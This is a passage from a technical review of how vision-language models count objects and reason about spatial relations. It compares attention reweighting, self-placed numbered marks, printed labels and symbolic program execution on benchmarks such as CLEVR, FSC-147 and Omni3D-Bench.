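The probe's near-perfect accuracy and the claim that the output layer is the main source of errors both call for some caution. The 17,496 test pictures consist of 729 layouts, each shown in 24 combinations of shape and colour. If versions of the same layout appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe could have recognised layouts instead of counting. The retrained output layers were tested on new layouts and were much less accurate than the probe.

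The gain was also much smaller on real images. When Alghisi and colleagues retrained the output layer on 3,000 photographs and tested it on other photographs, accuracy rose by only 4.5 points on average, to 62%. These images contain clutter and hidden objects, and a better output layer cannot recover details that earlier layers missed. Even on the synthetic pictures, adding other shapes as distractors reduced the original models' accuracy by 14 to 23 points on average, depending on how similar the distractors were to the target.

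### Redirecting attention

Another approach changes how strongly the language model draws on the image. At each layer, attention assigns every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, multiplied these weights by chosen factors while the model was running. If aⱼ is the original weight of token j and fⱼ its factor, the new weight is

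fⱼaⱼ / Σ fₖaₖ.

Doubling the weights of all visual tokens makes the model rely more on the image. In a more selective version, the researchers used a segmenter to mark the objects, then doubled the weights of patches containing objects and halved those of background patches. They tried 18 strategies on Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B, using synthetic pictures with up to 50 objects and photographs from FSC-147, a counting benchmark.

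Doubling the weight of all visual tokens in every layer cut Qwen's accuracy on the synthetic pictures from 33% to 7%. Removing nearly all attention to text, which includes the question, reduced accuracy to zero. The selective version, applied only to the late layers, raised accuracy from 33% to 35% on the synthetic pictures and from 22% to 26% on the photographs.

Sengupta and colleagues' results for Kimi don't support their conclusion that guidance from object masks makes such interventions reliable. The same strategy lowered Kimi's accuracy from 32% to 30% on the synthetic pictures and from 16% to 14% on the photographs, and none of the 18 strategies raised its accuracy on the synthetic set. Some did reduce the average size of its errors relative to the true count. Suppressing attention to the image, for example, cut that error from 14% to 9% but also lowered the share of exactly correct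 answers from 32% to 20%.

More attention to the objects may not help much, because a lack of attention does not seem to be the main problem. Sengupta and colleagues mapped attention in two models, and both distributed it similarly over pictures with fewer than 10 objects and pictures with more than 30, but made much larger errors on the latter. The selective strategy also needs a segmenter to find the objects first, and a program could then count the masks directly.

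## Counting dots and crowded photographs with numbered marks

Children learn to count larger sets by touching each object as they say its number, which helps them avoid skipping an object or counting it twice. A VLM can similarly draw a mark on each object it counts. Google added this ability to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 under the name Agentic Vision. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a three-step loop in which the model makes a plan, writes and runs Python code that crops, rotates or draws on the image, and receives the altered image before it answers. To count the digits on a hand, the model draws a box and a number over each finger it identifies.

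Google reports that running code improves quality by 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks. The figure covers many kinds of task, so it doesn't show how much counting improved. Some of the gain probably comes from zooming in on small details. InfoQ's *Google Supercharges Gemini 3 Flash with Agentic Vision* (2026) cites no test of finger counting, but it mentions Reddit users who said ChatGPT had long worked in a similar way and still could not count fingers reliably.

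Only the drawing of the numbered boxes is exact, although Doshi writes that they base the answer on "pixel-perfect understanding". If a pictured hand has six fingers but the model generates coordinates for only five boxes, Python will draw five boxes at those coordinates, number them 1 to 5 and return 5 whenever the code computes the length of the list. The model generates both the coordinates and the code, and it also has to detect the missed finger when the marked image comes back. In Vo and colleagues' test, o4-mini miscounted the legs of nearly all the altered animals even with Python tools.

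### Tools that only draw and crop

*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests how much marking helps when the model has to find every object itself. Its program, CountAgent, offers a VLM four tools, which draw a numbered tag at a given point, enlarge a region, grey out objects already counted and lay a coordinate grid over the picture. None of the tools recognises anything, so the test is narrower than Agentic Vision, where the model can write any image-processing code.

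In each turn, the model outputs one action, such as a list of points to tag. The program draws and numbers the tags, returns the marked picture, and prompts the model to check whether each tag is on a different object and whether any object is still untagged. The model can then add tags, use another tool or answer, with a limit of six tool calls.

In a pilot, the program read coordinates as pixels, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave them on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so all its tags landed in the wrong places. The model repeated the same points four times even though it was shown the result. The researchers then switched every model to the 0-to-1,000 scale.

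The study used 682 images. Of these, 302 are computer-drawn, mostly black dots on white, with up to 200 dots each. Another 180 are photographs from the PixMo-Count benchmark showing 2 to 10 objects, and 200 are photographs from FSC-147 showing 8 to 80 objects. The nine models included Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5, all at low reasoning effort where they had that setting. The study did not include the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

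### Omitted, duplicate and phantom marks

Unlike a direct answer, the tags record what the model counted. For the dots and the FSC-147 photographs, Jia and colleagues know where every object is, so a program can check each tag. It pairs tags with objects to minimize the total distance between them, and rejects any pair farther apart than half the typical distance between neighbouring objects or 15 pixels, whichever is larger.

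An object without a tag is an omission. An extra tag near an object that already has one is a duplicate, and a tag that is not near any object is a phantom. The number of tags is therefore

tags = objects − omissions + duplicates + phantoms.

In a photograph of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags, all on apples, and answered 24. The audit shows that it missed one apple. For a picture of 46 logs, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 32 directly and 46 after three rounds of tagging. It had missed two logs, tagged another twice and put one tag on nothing, so the errors cancelled out and exact-match scoring counts the answer as correct.

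The audit is less reliable for photographs than for dots because FSC-147 records only an approximate centre for each object. A tag at one end of a long object can therefore count as both a phantom and an omission.

### From 3 dots to 150

Jia and colleagues first measured how many dots each model could count without tools. They smoothed each model's accuracy curve so that it never rises as the number of dots increases, then defined the model's range as the largest number of dots at which exact-match accuracy is still at least 80%.

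The range was 150 dots for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 6 or 7 for five other models. Grok 4.20 had the shortest range, 3 dots, but it was tested on only a few pictures for each number of dots, and the 95% interval for its range runs from 3 to 20. Beyond their range, all the models mostly counted too few dots.

Some models reason before giving these direct answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash generated a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 3,146 for pictures with 150 dots. These tokens may well include a tally. With reasoning off, GPT-5 mini's range fell from 7 dots to 2. The two Qwen3-VL models in the study used no reasoning tokens.

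Photographs were harder than dots. The models' direct answers were right 59% to 92% of the time on photographs with 2 to 10 objects, and 11% to 52% of the time on those with 8 to 80. Even the two strongest Gemini models fell from at least 70% accuracy on photographs with 8 to 15 objects to about 20% on those with 61 to 80. The results for crowded scenes come from a single benchmark, as is common in this field. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) notes that claims of general-purpose counting in images still rest largely on FSC-147.

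### What marking changes

The table shows the percentage of exact matches for direct answers and for answers after tagging, on the 240 images given to all nine models. Pointing error is the typical distance between a correct tag and its object, in thousandths of the image's shorter side.

| Model | Pointing error | Dots: direct | Dots: tags | 2–10 objects: direct | 2–10 objects: tags | 8–80 objects: direct | 8–80 objects: tags |
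|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 100 | 94 | 88.9 | 86.7 | 52 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.1 | 36 | 50 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 23 | 22 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | 48 | 36 | 65.6 | 78.9 | 25 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.7 | 96 | 96 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 51 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | 52 | 38 | 62.2 | 57.8 | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.4 | 54 | 28 | 58.9 | 67.8 | 14 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.9 | 72 | 62 | 74.4 | 82.2 | 24 | 21 |
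| Grok 4.20 | 34.1 | 66 | 50 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 22 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 48 | 18 | 66.7 | 65.6 | 12 | 12 |

Only six of the 27 differences are too large to explain by chance. In those six cases, tagging improved results for Flash-Lite on dots and Qwen3-VL-32B on photographs with few objects, but worsened results on dots for Qwen3-VL-8B, GPT-5 mini and both Grok models. Tagging made no reliable difference on the crowded photographs.

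Imprecise pointing explains much of the poor performance on dots. In a picture 768 pixels wide, Gemini 3.7 Flash is typically off by about 1 pixel and GPT-5 mini by about 31, while most dots are only 28 pixels across. Across both dots and crowded photographs, GPT-5 mini left 79 of every 100 objects untagged and placed 32 phantom tags.

Jia and colleagues conclude that pointing at objects helps a model count only if it can already point well. The results on dots mostly fit this, but those on photographs with few objects don't. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 gained 8 to 9 points on those photographs despite pointing badly, though chance could explain either gain. The objects in such photographs are often large, so a tag can be far from an object's centre and still land on it.

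Tagging also raised the number of dots that some weaker models could count reliably, from 7 to 20 for Flash-Lite and from 7 to 12 for Qwen3-VL-32B. But failures above those counts could be severe. On the 272 pictures with up to 60 dots, tagging raised Qwen3-VL-32B's exact-match rate from 60.7% to 68.0% but also raised its mean absolute error from 1.6 to 17.5. The model occasionally generated a long run of coordinates unrelated to the dots.

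On crowded photographs, models that pointed well failed mostly by skipping objects. Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects and tagged 4 twice. It rarely corrected itself, adding a second round of tags in 17% of its attempts. The check that asked about untagged objects may have done harm, since Flash-Lite's accuracy on a set of harder images rose from 39.9% to 45.5% without it. With the check, Flash-Lite more often gave a count higher than the number of objects it had tagged, and those answers were right only 17% of the time.

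Seeing the tags added little to the models' accuracy. When models listed coordinates in a single reply, without drawing them, they did at least as well as with tagging in 11 of 15 comparisons. For crowded photographs, though, Flash-Lite's lists had more than twice as many phantoms as its tagging did.

The order in which a model tags dots should not affect its count. When Flash-Lite tagged the same dots twice in the same order, it reached the same total for 65% of pictures, but when it tagged them in opposite orders, the totals matched for only 44%. Gemini 3.7 Flash's totals matched about equally often either way, at 87% and 86%. Reordering a list doesn't change its length, so the differences must come from which points the model generates or from the total it states.

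### Letting code count the marks

In CountAgent, the model gives the final count itself, and this count can differ from the number of tags. Jia and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the tags by secretly removing a correct one after the first round. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced the missing tag in 84% of cases, Flash-Lite in 57%, and GPT-5 mini in 33%. For the first two models, the final count usually matched the number of tags visible at the end.

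When a model's announced number differed from the number of tags it had placed, the announced number was closer to the truth in 83% of cases, so replacing it with a tag count would usually have made the answer worse. Code counts the tags exactly, but if a model skips four objects out of five, that count is far too low.

Training a model to point reverses this result. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with three to eight billion parameters on pictures of coloured shapes. They trained one version of each model to state the count directly and another to list each object's coordinates first. The training pictures showed at most nine objects, and the test pictures showed 10 to 18. They repeated the experiment with photographs of objects placed in indoor scenes, training on up to 10 objects and testing on 11 to 20.

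The table gives exact match in per cent. "Points" means that code ignored the model's stated number and counted its coordinates.

| Model | Shapes: direct | Shapes: stated after pointing | Shapes: points | Photographs: direct | Photographs: stated after pointing | Photographs: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.9 | 19.4 | 80.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0 | 46.2 | 95.0 | 8.8 | 25.7 | 33.5 |
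| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 30.2 | 72.2 | 92.2 | 12.6 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 45.5 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 18.8 | 25.9 | 31.0 |

Counting the coordinates in code gave the best result in every row. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on shapes, it was right about twice as often as the total the model stated after listing the same points. The stated total matched the number of listed points in only 49% of cases, so the model could find more objects than it had learned to count but could not reliably add them up, as code can.

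Before this training, asking the models to point made them less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 23.4% of the shape pictures correctly when it stated a number directly, 14.0% when it pointed first, and 13.0% when code counted its points. Gemma 4 E4B, a newer model that the researchers did not train, was also less accurate when it pointed.

When counting, the trained models seem to rely more on the coordinates they have written than on the picture. When Alghisi and colleagues gave them the correct coordinates and a black image, accuracy fell by less than two points. When they deleted one coordinate and left the picture intact, accuracy fell by more than 80 points, because the models did not detect the missing object. The final count therefore depends almost entirely on how accurately the model lists the coordinates, whether the model or code then counts them.

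On photographs, the best of these trained models counted only a third of the scenes correctly. Those scenes contain stacked and partly hidden objects, and a tally of points leaves out any object the model did not point at.

### Numbers already printed on the shapes

In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) also tested pictures that already have labels, using ReGap-Bench, a set of 1,000 computer-drawn scenes. In its counting task, each scene contains 5 to 47 outlined shapes, and the question is how many belong to one class, such as parallelograms. One version of each scene has a number printed above every shape, in order row by row. The shapes, question and correct answer stay the same.

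The printed numbers raised counting accuracy for all five models tested, by an average of 11.3 points. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-VL-30B each gained about 17 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each gained 6. Grey shading inside the shapes added only 1.7 points on average, and faint grid lines lowered accuracy by 4.1, so adding marks does not in itself improve counting. Larger models also benefited from the numbers, which added 9 to 23.5 points across six sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 235 billion parameters.

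Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to a "reference gap", meaning that a model can detect the objects but loses track of which one its words refer to. On an unlabelled picture, GPT-5.4 mini used phrases like "on the left side" and counted one ellipse twice. On the labelled version, it listed the ellipses by number and got the right answer. The researchers also sorted two models' responses by how they referred to the shapes. On plain pictures, Flash-Lite numbered the shapes itself in 52% of its responses and went through them by row or column in another 31.5%. GPT-5.4 mini did either in only 15.5%, which may be why it gained more from the printed numbers.

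As evidence that perception was not the problem, they report that Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes in a scene correctly 96.5% of the time and classified a single cropped shape correctly 95.9% of the time, yet counted the shapes of one class correctly in only 72% of scenes. But small errors add up. A scene has 19 shapes on average, and if a model judged each of them independently with 95.9% accuracy, it would get all of them right with a probability of

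0.959¹⁹ ≈ 45%.

This estimate is lower than the observed 72%, so misread shapes alone could account for the errors. It is rough, because many shapes are easy to rule out and two mistakes can cancel each other out. The gain from printed numbers is better evidence for a reference gap, because adding numbers does not change the shapes.

### Why printed labels are easier to use

ReGap-Bench's program prints its labels from the exact positions it used to draw the scene. Every shape gets one number and no number marks an empty spot, so the model only has to go through the numbers and judge each shape. In CountAgent, the model has to find each object before a mark can help it keep track. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most precise model at pointing to objects, left 14.5 of every 100 objects untagged.

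The two studies also set different tasks. Counting identical dots is mostly a matter of finding them, and printed numbers would reveal the answer because the highest number is the count. ReGap-Bench avoids this by asking about one class among several. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gained 6 points from printed numbers on shapes and 14 from its own tags on dots, but nothing from its own tags on photographs. Self-placed tags can therefore help when the objects are easy to find. Neither study compared printed numbers with self-placed tags on the same pictures, which would be the most direct test.

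The effect of grid lines also depends on the task. Adding a grid to the tagging tool raised Flash-Lite's accuracy in CountAgent from 39.9% to 45.5%, but the grids in ReGap-Bench made counting worse. CountAgent's grid is labeled with coordinates, which can help a model place its tags but are of no use when it only has to classify shapes.

A strong agent may be able to add useful labels itself. Chen and colleagues gave a GPT-5.5 agent written rules, example pictures and a drawing script, then tested it on 100 questions about street maps. On the 41 questions for which it chose to draw numbers, it averaged 70.1%, compared with 63.7% without the rules and script, a gain equivalent to fewer than three questions. On photographs, a separately trained segmenter could supply the labels.

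### Looking at one object after another

Marks and labels might also help because models lack a way to inspect an image step by step. People recognise up to about four objects at a glance, but for larger or more confusing sets they move their attention from one object to the next. A VLM generates text step by step, but it does not normally look at the image again in the same way. Budny, Ghods and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do worst on the pictures that take people longest (*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, 2025).

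People and models saw pictures of one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or overlapping, and either all one colour or all different colours. People answered as quickly and accurately as they could, and their reaction time served as a measure of how much step-by-step inspection a picture needed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The direct answers come from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the last column comes from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

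| Shapes | People | Direct answers | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, one colour | 98.7 | 85.0 | 95.6 |
| Separate, different colours | 98.5 | 91.3 | 99.7 |
| Overlapping, one colour | 69.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Overlapping, different colours | 71.8 | 61.7 | 72.1 |

Models did worse where people took longer, with a correlation of −0.97. The same pattern appeared in finding the odd one out among geometric figures and in recognising rotated letters.

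The correlation does not prove that models make errors because they don't inspect the shapes step by step. Overlapping shapes are also harder to see, which would itself slow people down and mislead models. Budny and colleagues write that people stayed accurate across conditions, but in their own data, people's accuracy fell by almost 30 points when the shapes overlapped.

When the shapes overlapped, giving them different colours raised the accuracy of the models' direct answers by 18 points, but raised people's accuracy by only 2. Budny and colleagues argue that colours let a model name each shape in its text, for example as "the red one", and so count it once. The numbers printed above the shapes in ReGap-Bench serve the same purpose.

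The researchers also gave o3 tools to crop and rotate the image, and tested it on pictures of eight shapes. It counted separate shapes correctly every time, but overlapping ones only 10% of the time when they were all one colour and 28% when the colours differed. People scored about 74% on both kinds of overlapping picture. Cropping can isolate a shape only if it doesn't overlap another.

Forcing models to look step by step did not improve their counts, which suggests that they lack something else as well. Jia and colleagues allowed only one new tag per turn, so that the model saw each tag before placing the next. Flash-Lite's accuracy on dots was 51.5%, compared with 54.4% when it could place many tags at once, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 94.1% to 85.3%. The slower method cut Flash-Lite's phantoms from 22 to 6 per 100 dots, but it cost 12 to 15 times as much, and both models often stopped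 before they had tagged everything. Gemini 3.7 Flash left 68% of the dots untagged, so most of its correct answers cannot have come from counting its tags.

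## Running a program on a table of objects

Code can count objects from a list of marked points. If each entry also records the object's shape, colour, size and position, code can answer questions with several steps, such as how many cubes are behind a red sphere and the same size as it. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is a benchmark of such questions, and running a program on a table of objects first clearly succeeded on this benchmark.

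### Simple shapes and long questions

CLEVR consists of 100,000 computer-drawn images and about a million questions. Each image shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The dataset contains a table of the objects in each image. Every question comes with a program made of small functions, such as "keep only the red objects" or "count". Running this program on the image's table gives the correct answer.

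In everyday speech, the meaning of "behind" depends on context, so Johnson and colleagues replaced it with a rule. They take the direction in which the camera points and project it onto the ground. Object A is behind object B if it lies further along that direction. With a and b as the objects' positions on the ground and v as the projected direction, this means

(a − b) · v > 0.

The rule always uses the camera's frame of reference. Of the models available at the time, the best answered 52% of CLEVR's counting questions correctly, and none did better than guessing when asked whether two objects had the same colour, size, shape or material.

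Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, separated seeing from computing. In their system, NS-VQA, a scene parser made of neural networks finds the objects and fills in the table. A question parser, another neural network, translates the question into a program. An executor, written in ordinary Python, runs the program on the table.

The question parser first learned from 270 questions with their correct programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 question templates. It then trained on questions without programs. The executor ran each program the parser generated, and the parser received a reward if the final answer was right. Some earlier systems had trained on all 700,000 programs in the training set.

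The table gives accuracy in per cent. MAC is a neural network that answers directly from the image and the question.

| | Counting questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86.7 | 92.6 |
| MAC | 97.1 | 98.9 |
| NS-VQA, 90 example programs | 64.5 | 74.4 |
| NS-VQA, 180 example programs | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| NS-VQA, 270 example programs | 99.7 | 99.8 |

MAC needed no example programs and had an error rate of 1.1%, compared with 0.2% for NS-VQA, so a system could do well on CLEVR without explicit computation. NS-VQA also produces a program that a person can check, which can reveal mistakes even when the answer is right. Yi and colleagues found that an earlier system, IEP, often produced long, incorrect programs that still gave the right answer.

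### Nine steps on five objects

Suppose the scene parser has produced the following table without errors. Depth is the position along the direction the camera points, so a larger value means further back.

| Row | Shape | Size | Colour | Material | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sphere | large | red | metal | 4.0 |
| 2 | cube | large | blue | rubber | 6.5 |
| 3 | cube | small | green | metal | 7.0 |
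| 4 | cube | large | grey | rubber | 4.3 |
| 5 | cylinder | large | yellow | metal | 8.0 |

A program built from functions like those in NS-VQA answers the question "How many cubes are behind the red sphere and the same size as it?" as follows.

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take all objects | rows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | Keep the red ones | row 1 |
| 3 | Keep the spheres | row 1 |
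| 4 | Check that exactly one object is left | row 1 |
| 5 | Find everything behind the object from step 4 | rows 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 6 | Find everything else of the same size as the object from step 4 | rows 2, 4, 5 |
| 7 | Keep what is in both step 5 and step 6 | rows 2, 4, 5 |
| 8 | Keep the cubes | rows 2, 4 |
| 9 | Count | 2 |

If the scene parser puts the grey cube at a depth of 3.9 instead of 4.3, step 5 returns rows 2, 3 and 5, step 7 returns rows 2 and 5, step 8 leaves only row 2, and the answer is 1. Every step runs correctly on valid input, so Python raises no error and nothing in the output shows that the answer is wrong.

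Whether an error matters depends on how close the objects are. The grey cube is 0.3 behind the sphere and the blue one 2.5, so the same mistake of 0.4 would not have changed the answer if it had affected the blue cube. If e₁ is the error in the sphere's depth and e₂ the error in the cube's, the program gets the relation wrong when

e₁ − e₂ ≥ true depth of cube − true depth of sphere.

A program could flag objects this close to the boundary, but it would need an estimate of how accurate the depths are, which NS-VQA's table doesn't include. Its scene parser discards any object that the detector scores below 0.9 and treats the others as certain.

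Some perception errors interrupt the program. If the scene parser labels the red sphere purple, step 2 finds nothing and the check in step 4 fails. But an interruption helps the user only if the system reports it. When the output of one step doesn't fit the next, NS-VQA raises an error flag and picks an answer at random, so the user still receives an ordinary-looking number.

### Why the success stayed within CLEVR

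NS-VQA's score is near-perfect largely because of how CLEVR was made. The benchmark's correct answers come from running programs on tables, and NS-VQA's executor uses the same kind of functions. If the system recovers the right table and program, its answer has to match. Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-built system with knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well on the benchmark without generalising to real scenes.

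NS-VQA's detector also has a fixed set of 48 classes, one for each combination of shape, material and colour, so it has no label for a cone or a mug. The executor can compute "left", "right", "in front" and "behind", but someone would have to write new functions for "touching" and "inside".

Yi and colleagues tested the system on changed pictures and questions. In one version of CLEVR, the training images contain cubes in four of the colours and cylinders in the other four, and the test images swap the two sets. NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, below all four neural networks in the comparison. The errors came from the table rather than the programs, because the scene parser had learned to infer shape from colour. With a shape detector that used greyscale images, accuracy rose to 98.4%.

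When people wrote their own questions about CLEVR images, NS-VQA answered at most 67.8% correctly. The images were the same kind as before, so most of the drop in accuracy probably came from errors in translating the questions into programs, or from questions that the fixed set of functions could not express. Increasing the number of example programs from 500 to 18,000 did not help.

Li, Zhang and colleagues note in *PURESPACE*, a newer benchmark of rotated and projected 3D shapes, that CLEVR is now largely saturated. This is true for models trained on CLEVR's own questions, but in 2025 CLEVR was still hard for general-purpose VLMs without that training.

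### Programs for photographs

For photographs, this method needs a detector that can find anything a question mentions and a parser that understands free wording. Open-vocabulary detectors can do the detection, and large language models can do the parsing. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) explains that earlier methods stalled because researchers could not collect enough example programs for everyday questions, and learning to write programs without examples was too difficult. A language model that has already learned to code can write these programs given only a description of the available functions or a few examples.

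*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which gives the language model GPT-3 example questions with hand-written programs and has it write a program for a new question. Each line of the program calls one of 20 modules, such as a detector, a cropping function or a small question-answering model. To find out whether a truck is to the left or right of some people in helmets, the program locates the people, crops the picture to the area on their left, and asks the small model whether that area contains a truck.

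ViperGPT generates free-form Python code instead of a sequence of these fixed modules, so its programs can use loops, sorting and arithmetic. When asked how many muffins each child can have for a fair split, it detects eight muffins and two children, divides, and returns 4. If the detector had missed one muffin, the whole-number division would have returned 3 without warning.

VisProg and ViperGPT both did better than the models they were built from, mostly by small margins. On questions from GQA, a benchmark of everyday photographs, VisProg scored 50.5%, compared with 47.8% for its question-answering model alone. That score came from a majority vote over five runs, and a single run without hand-picked examples scored 48.2%. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for the model it used for simple visual questions. Its gain was larger on finding the object that a phrase describes,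 where it scored 72.0%, compared with 55.0% for its detector alone.

Gupta and Kembhavi also inspected about 100 of VisProg's GQA answers by hand. Wrong programs were the most common cause of error and affected 16% of the questions. A better detector alone would not have corrected these answers.

The rules in a program can be wrong even when the code runs. VisProg treats "behind" as "above in the image" and crops the picture accordingly. This often works for objects standing on a floor, but it fails for a lamp hanging in front of a sofa. ViperGPT has a tool for estimating depth, but its programs also often confuse "behind" with "above", according to *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* (Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). A reader can find both mistakes in the code.

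### A system that writes its own functions

Marsili and colleagues designed VADAR to remove the limits of a fixed set of functions. It starts with a few basic functions that locate objects, estimate the depth at a point, ask GPT-4o about a marked object, measure an object's size in pixels, and check whether two points are on the same object. A language model reads 15 questions without their answers and proposes more functions that could be useful, such as one that counts the objects to the left of another. It then writes the code for each function, and Python runs it on placeholder inputs. If a function depends on another that doesn't exist yet, the system writes that one first.

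For each question, the language model then writes a program using these functions, without seeing the image. If Python reports an error, the model tries again, up to five times. This catches misspelled names and missing functions, but not a wrong depth or the program in the example above that returns 1 instead of 2, because neither causes a Python error.

The researchers tested VADAR on 1,155 CLEVR questions and on their own Omni3D-Bench, which has 500 questions about real scenes. One Omni3D-Bench question gives the height of the frontmost chair as 6 metres and asks for the height of the table. The made-up measurement prevents a model from answering with a typical table height. When the answer is a measurement, an estimate earns partial credit based on its relative error; for example, an estimate that is 18% too high scores 70%.

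To separate program errors from perception errors on CLEVR, Marsili and colleagues also replaced the vision tools with functions that returned values from the true scene table. Omni3D-Bench has no complete scene table for its photographs, so they checked by hand whether the programs for 50 of its questions were correct. The results table gives scores in per cent.

| System | CLEVR | CLEVR, perfect tools | Omni3D-Bench | 50 Omni3D questions, perfect tools |
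|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADAR | 53.6 | 83.0 | 40.4 | 94.4 |
| ViperGPT | 26.2 | 42.6 | 26.7 | 54.9 |
| VisProg | 31.2 | 39.9 | 13.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 58.4 | – | 42.9 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct answer | 58.9 | – | 32.2 | – |

VADAR did far better than the two older systems, though ViperGPT used GPT-3.5, an older language model that suited it better. VADAR used GPT-4o to write its programs and to identify colours and materials, but it did not beat GPT-4o's direct answers overall on either benchmark. On counting questions alone, VADAR scored 53.3% and GPT-4o 52.3% on CLEVR, while VADAR scored 21.7% and GPT-4o 28.1% on Omni3D-Bench.

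On CLEVR, perfect vision tools raised VADAR's score by 29.4 points, and faulty programs accounted for the 17 points still missing, so perception was the larger problem. The true share of faulty programs is probably above 17%, since a wrong program can still answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck. For ViperGPT and VisProg, faulty programs were the larger problem. Even with perfect vision, they failed on more than half of the CLEVR questions because their programs often left out part of the question.

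The 94.4% on photographs is less certain because it comes from 50 questions and depends on human judgement of the code. The questions may also be easier than average, since GPT-4o's direct answers scored 53.7% on them and 42.9% on the whole benchmark.

Marsili and colleagues report on their project page that the most common errors are missed objects and wrong answers about an object's attributes, and that severe occlusion is especially harmful. VADAR also struggles with questions that need five or more steps. In one failed program, the code did not exclude the first object, although the question was about "another" one.

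VADAR's answers also varied more from run to run than GPT-4o's direct answers. In their supplement, Marsili and colleagues report a standard deviation over three runs of 2.9 points for VADAR and 1.4 for GPT-4o on CLEVR, and 1.8 and 0.6 on Omni3D-Bench. A finished program runs deterministically, but a language model writes the programs by sampling, so a new run can produce a different program for the same question.

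### Checking results along the way

VADAR's direct successors change the point at which the model writes code. *Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) criticizes VADAR for inventing its functions before solving any problems. Its own system first solves problems with basic tools, then turns recurring parts of its solutions into functions.

*SpatialClaw* (2026) lets the model write a short piece of code, look at the result, and decide on the next piece. Its instructions tell the model to compare what it sees with what it computes and to investigate any mismatch. In the grey cube example, this check could reveal that the cube is behind the sphere in the picture but in front of it in the table.

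A controlled test with the open model Gemma4-31B, which gmagazine summarises, held the tools and the prompt constant. Averaged over 20 spatial benchmarks, the model scored 53.4% without tools, 55.2% when it wrote a whole program at once, and 59.9% when it worked step by step. Running code therefore helped only a little until the model could react to intermediate results. With the same model, VADAR averaged 40.5% and pySpatial, a later system that writes programs to reconstruct a scene in 3D, averaged 47.8%, both below the model's score without tools. VADAR's figure has an asterisk in the summary, so it may not be fully comparable, but pySpatial's does not.

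Tools can also help a stronger model. *S-Agent* (2026) reports that its spatial tools raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 4.5 points on MMSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions that each involve several images. Other agents, such as the one in *Geometrically Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (2026), put formal constraints on the model's plan before the model writes geometry code.

### Is space easy once it is symbolic?

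In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, Rezaee (2026) argues that reasoning about spatial relations is "within reach once structure is made symbolic". In this view, language models have trouble with continuous geometry in images but do well when given the scene as discrete facts, such as a grid with named cells.

Rezaee separates abilities that a single test score mixes together. A representation preserves spatial information if it still contains what the task needs, and a system computes with that information if it applies the right operation. In the example with the misplaced grey cube, the program computed correctly, but the table had not preserved the cube's position. In the BedBench experiments, the model gave the wrong numbers even though the visual tokens had preserved the block counts.

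The main evidence for the claim about symbolic scenes is the 2024 benchmark by Wang, Ming and colleagues, on which language models given a scene as text did better than VLMs given the image. This is better evidence that VLMs make errors in perceiving images than that language models reason well about space.

Other experiments support Rezaee only for short tasks. Two of Khemlani and colleagues' models did well when sentences replaced the pictures of two objects, and BedBench's fine-tuned model could pick the highest of its own written counts. But Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues trained models to point, and one of these often miscounted the coordinates it had listed, even though the list was fully symbolic.

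VADAR scored 83.0% on CLEVR with perfect tools. Its language model wrote code, and Python made the comparisons that determined which objects were behind others. Rezaee calls this orchestration and distinguishes it from cases in which the language model does the spatial computation itself. VADAR's score therefore measures a different ability from the one Rezaee's argument is about, and is weaker support for that argument than it appears.

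Rezaee's evidence on images is also open to question. Part of the evidence that VLMs make little use of spatial structure is that their predictions change little when researchers shuffle the image patches. But Cui and colleagues' experiments showed that models judge left and right from position information the vision encoder has already added, and that the later order of the visual tokens hardly matters. If the shuffling happens after the encoder, a small effect does not mean that the model ignores where things are.

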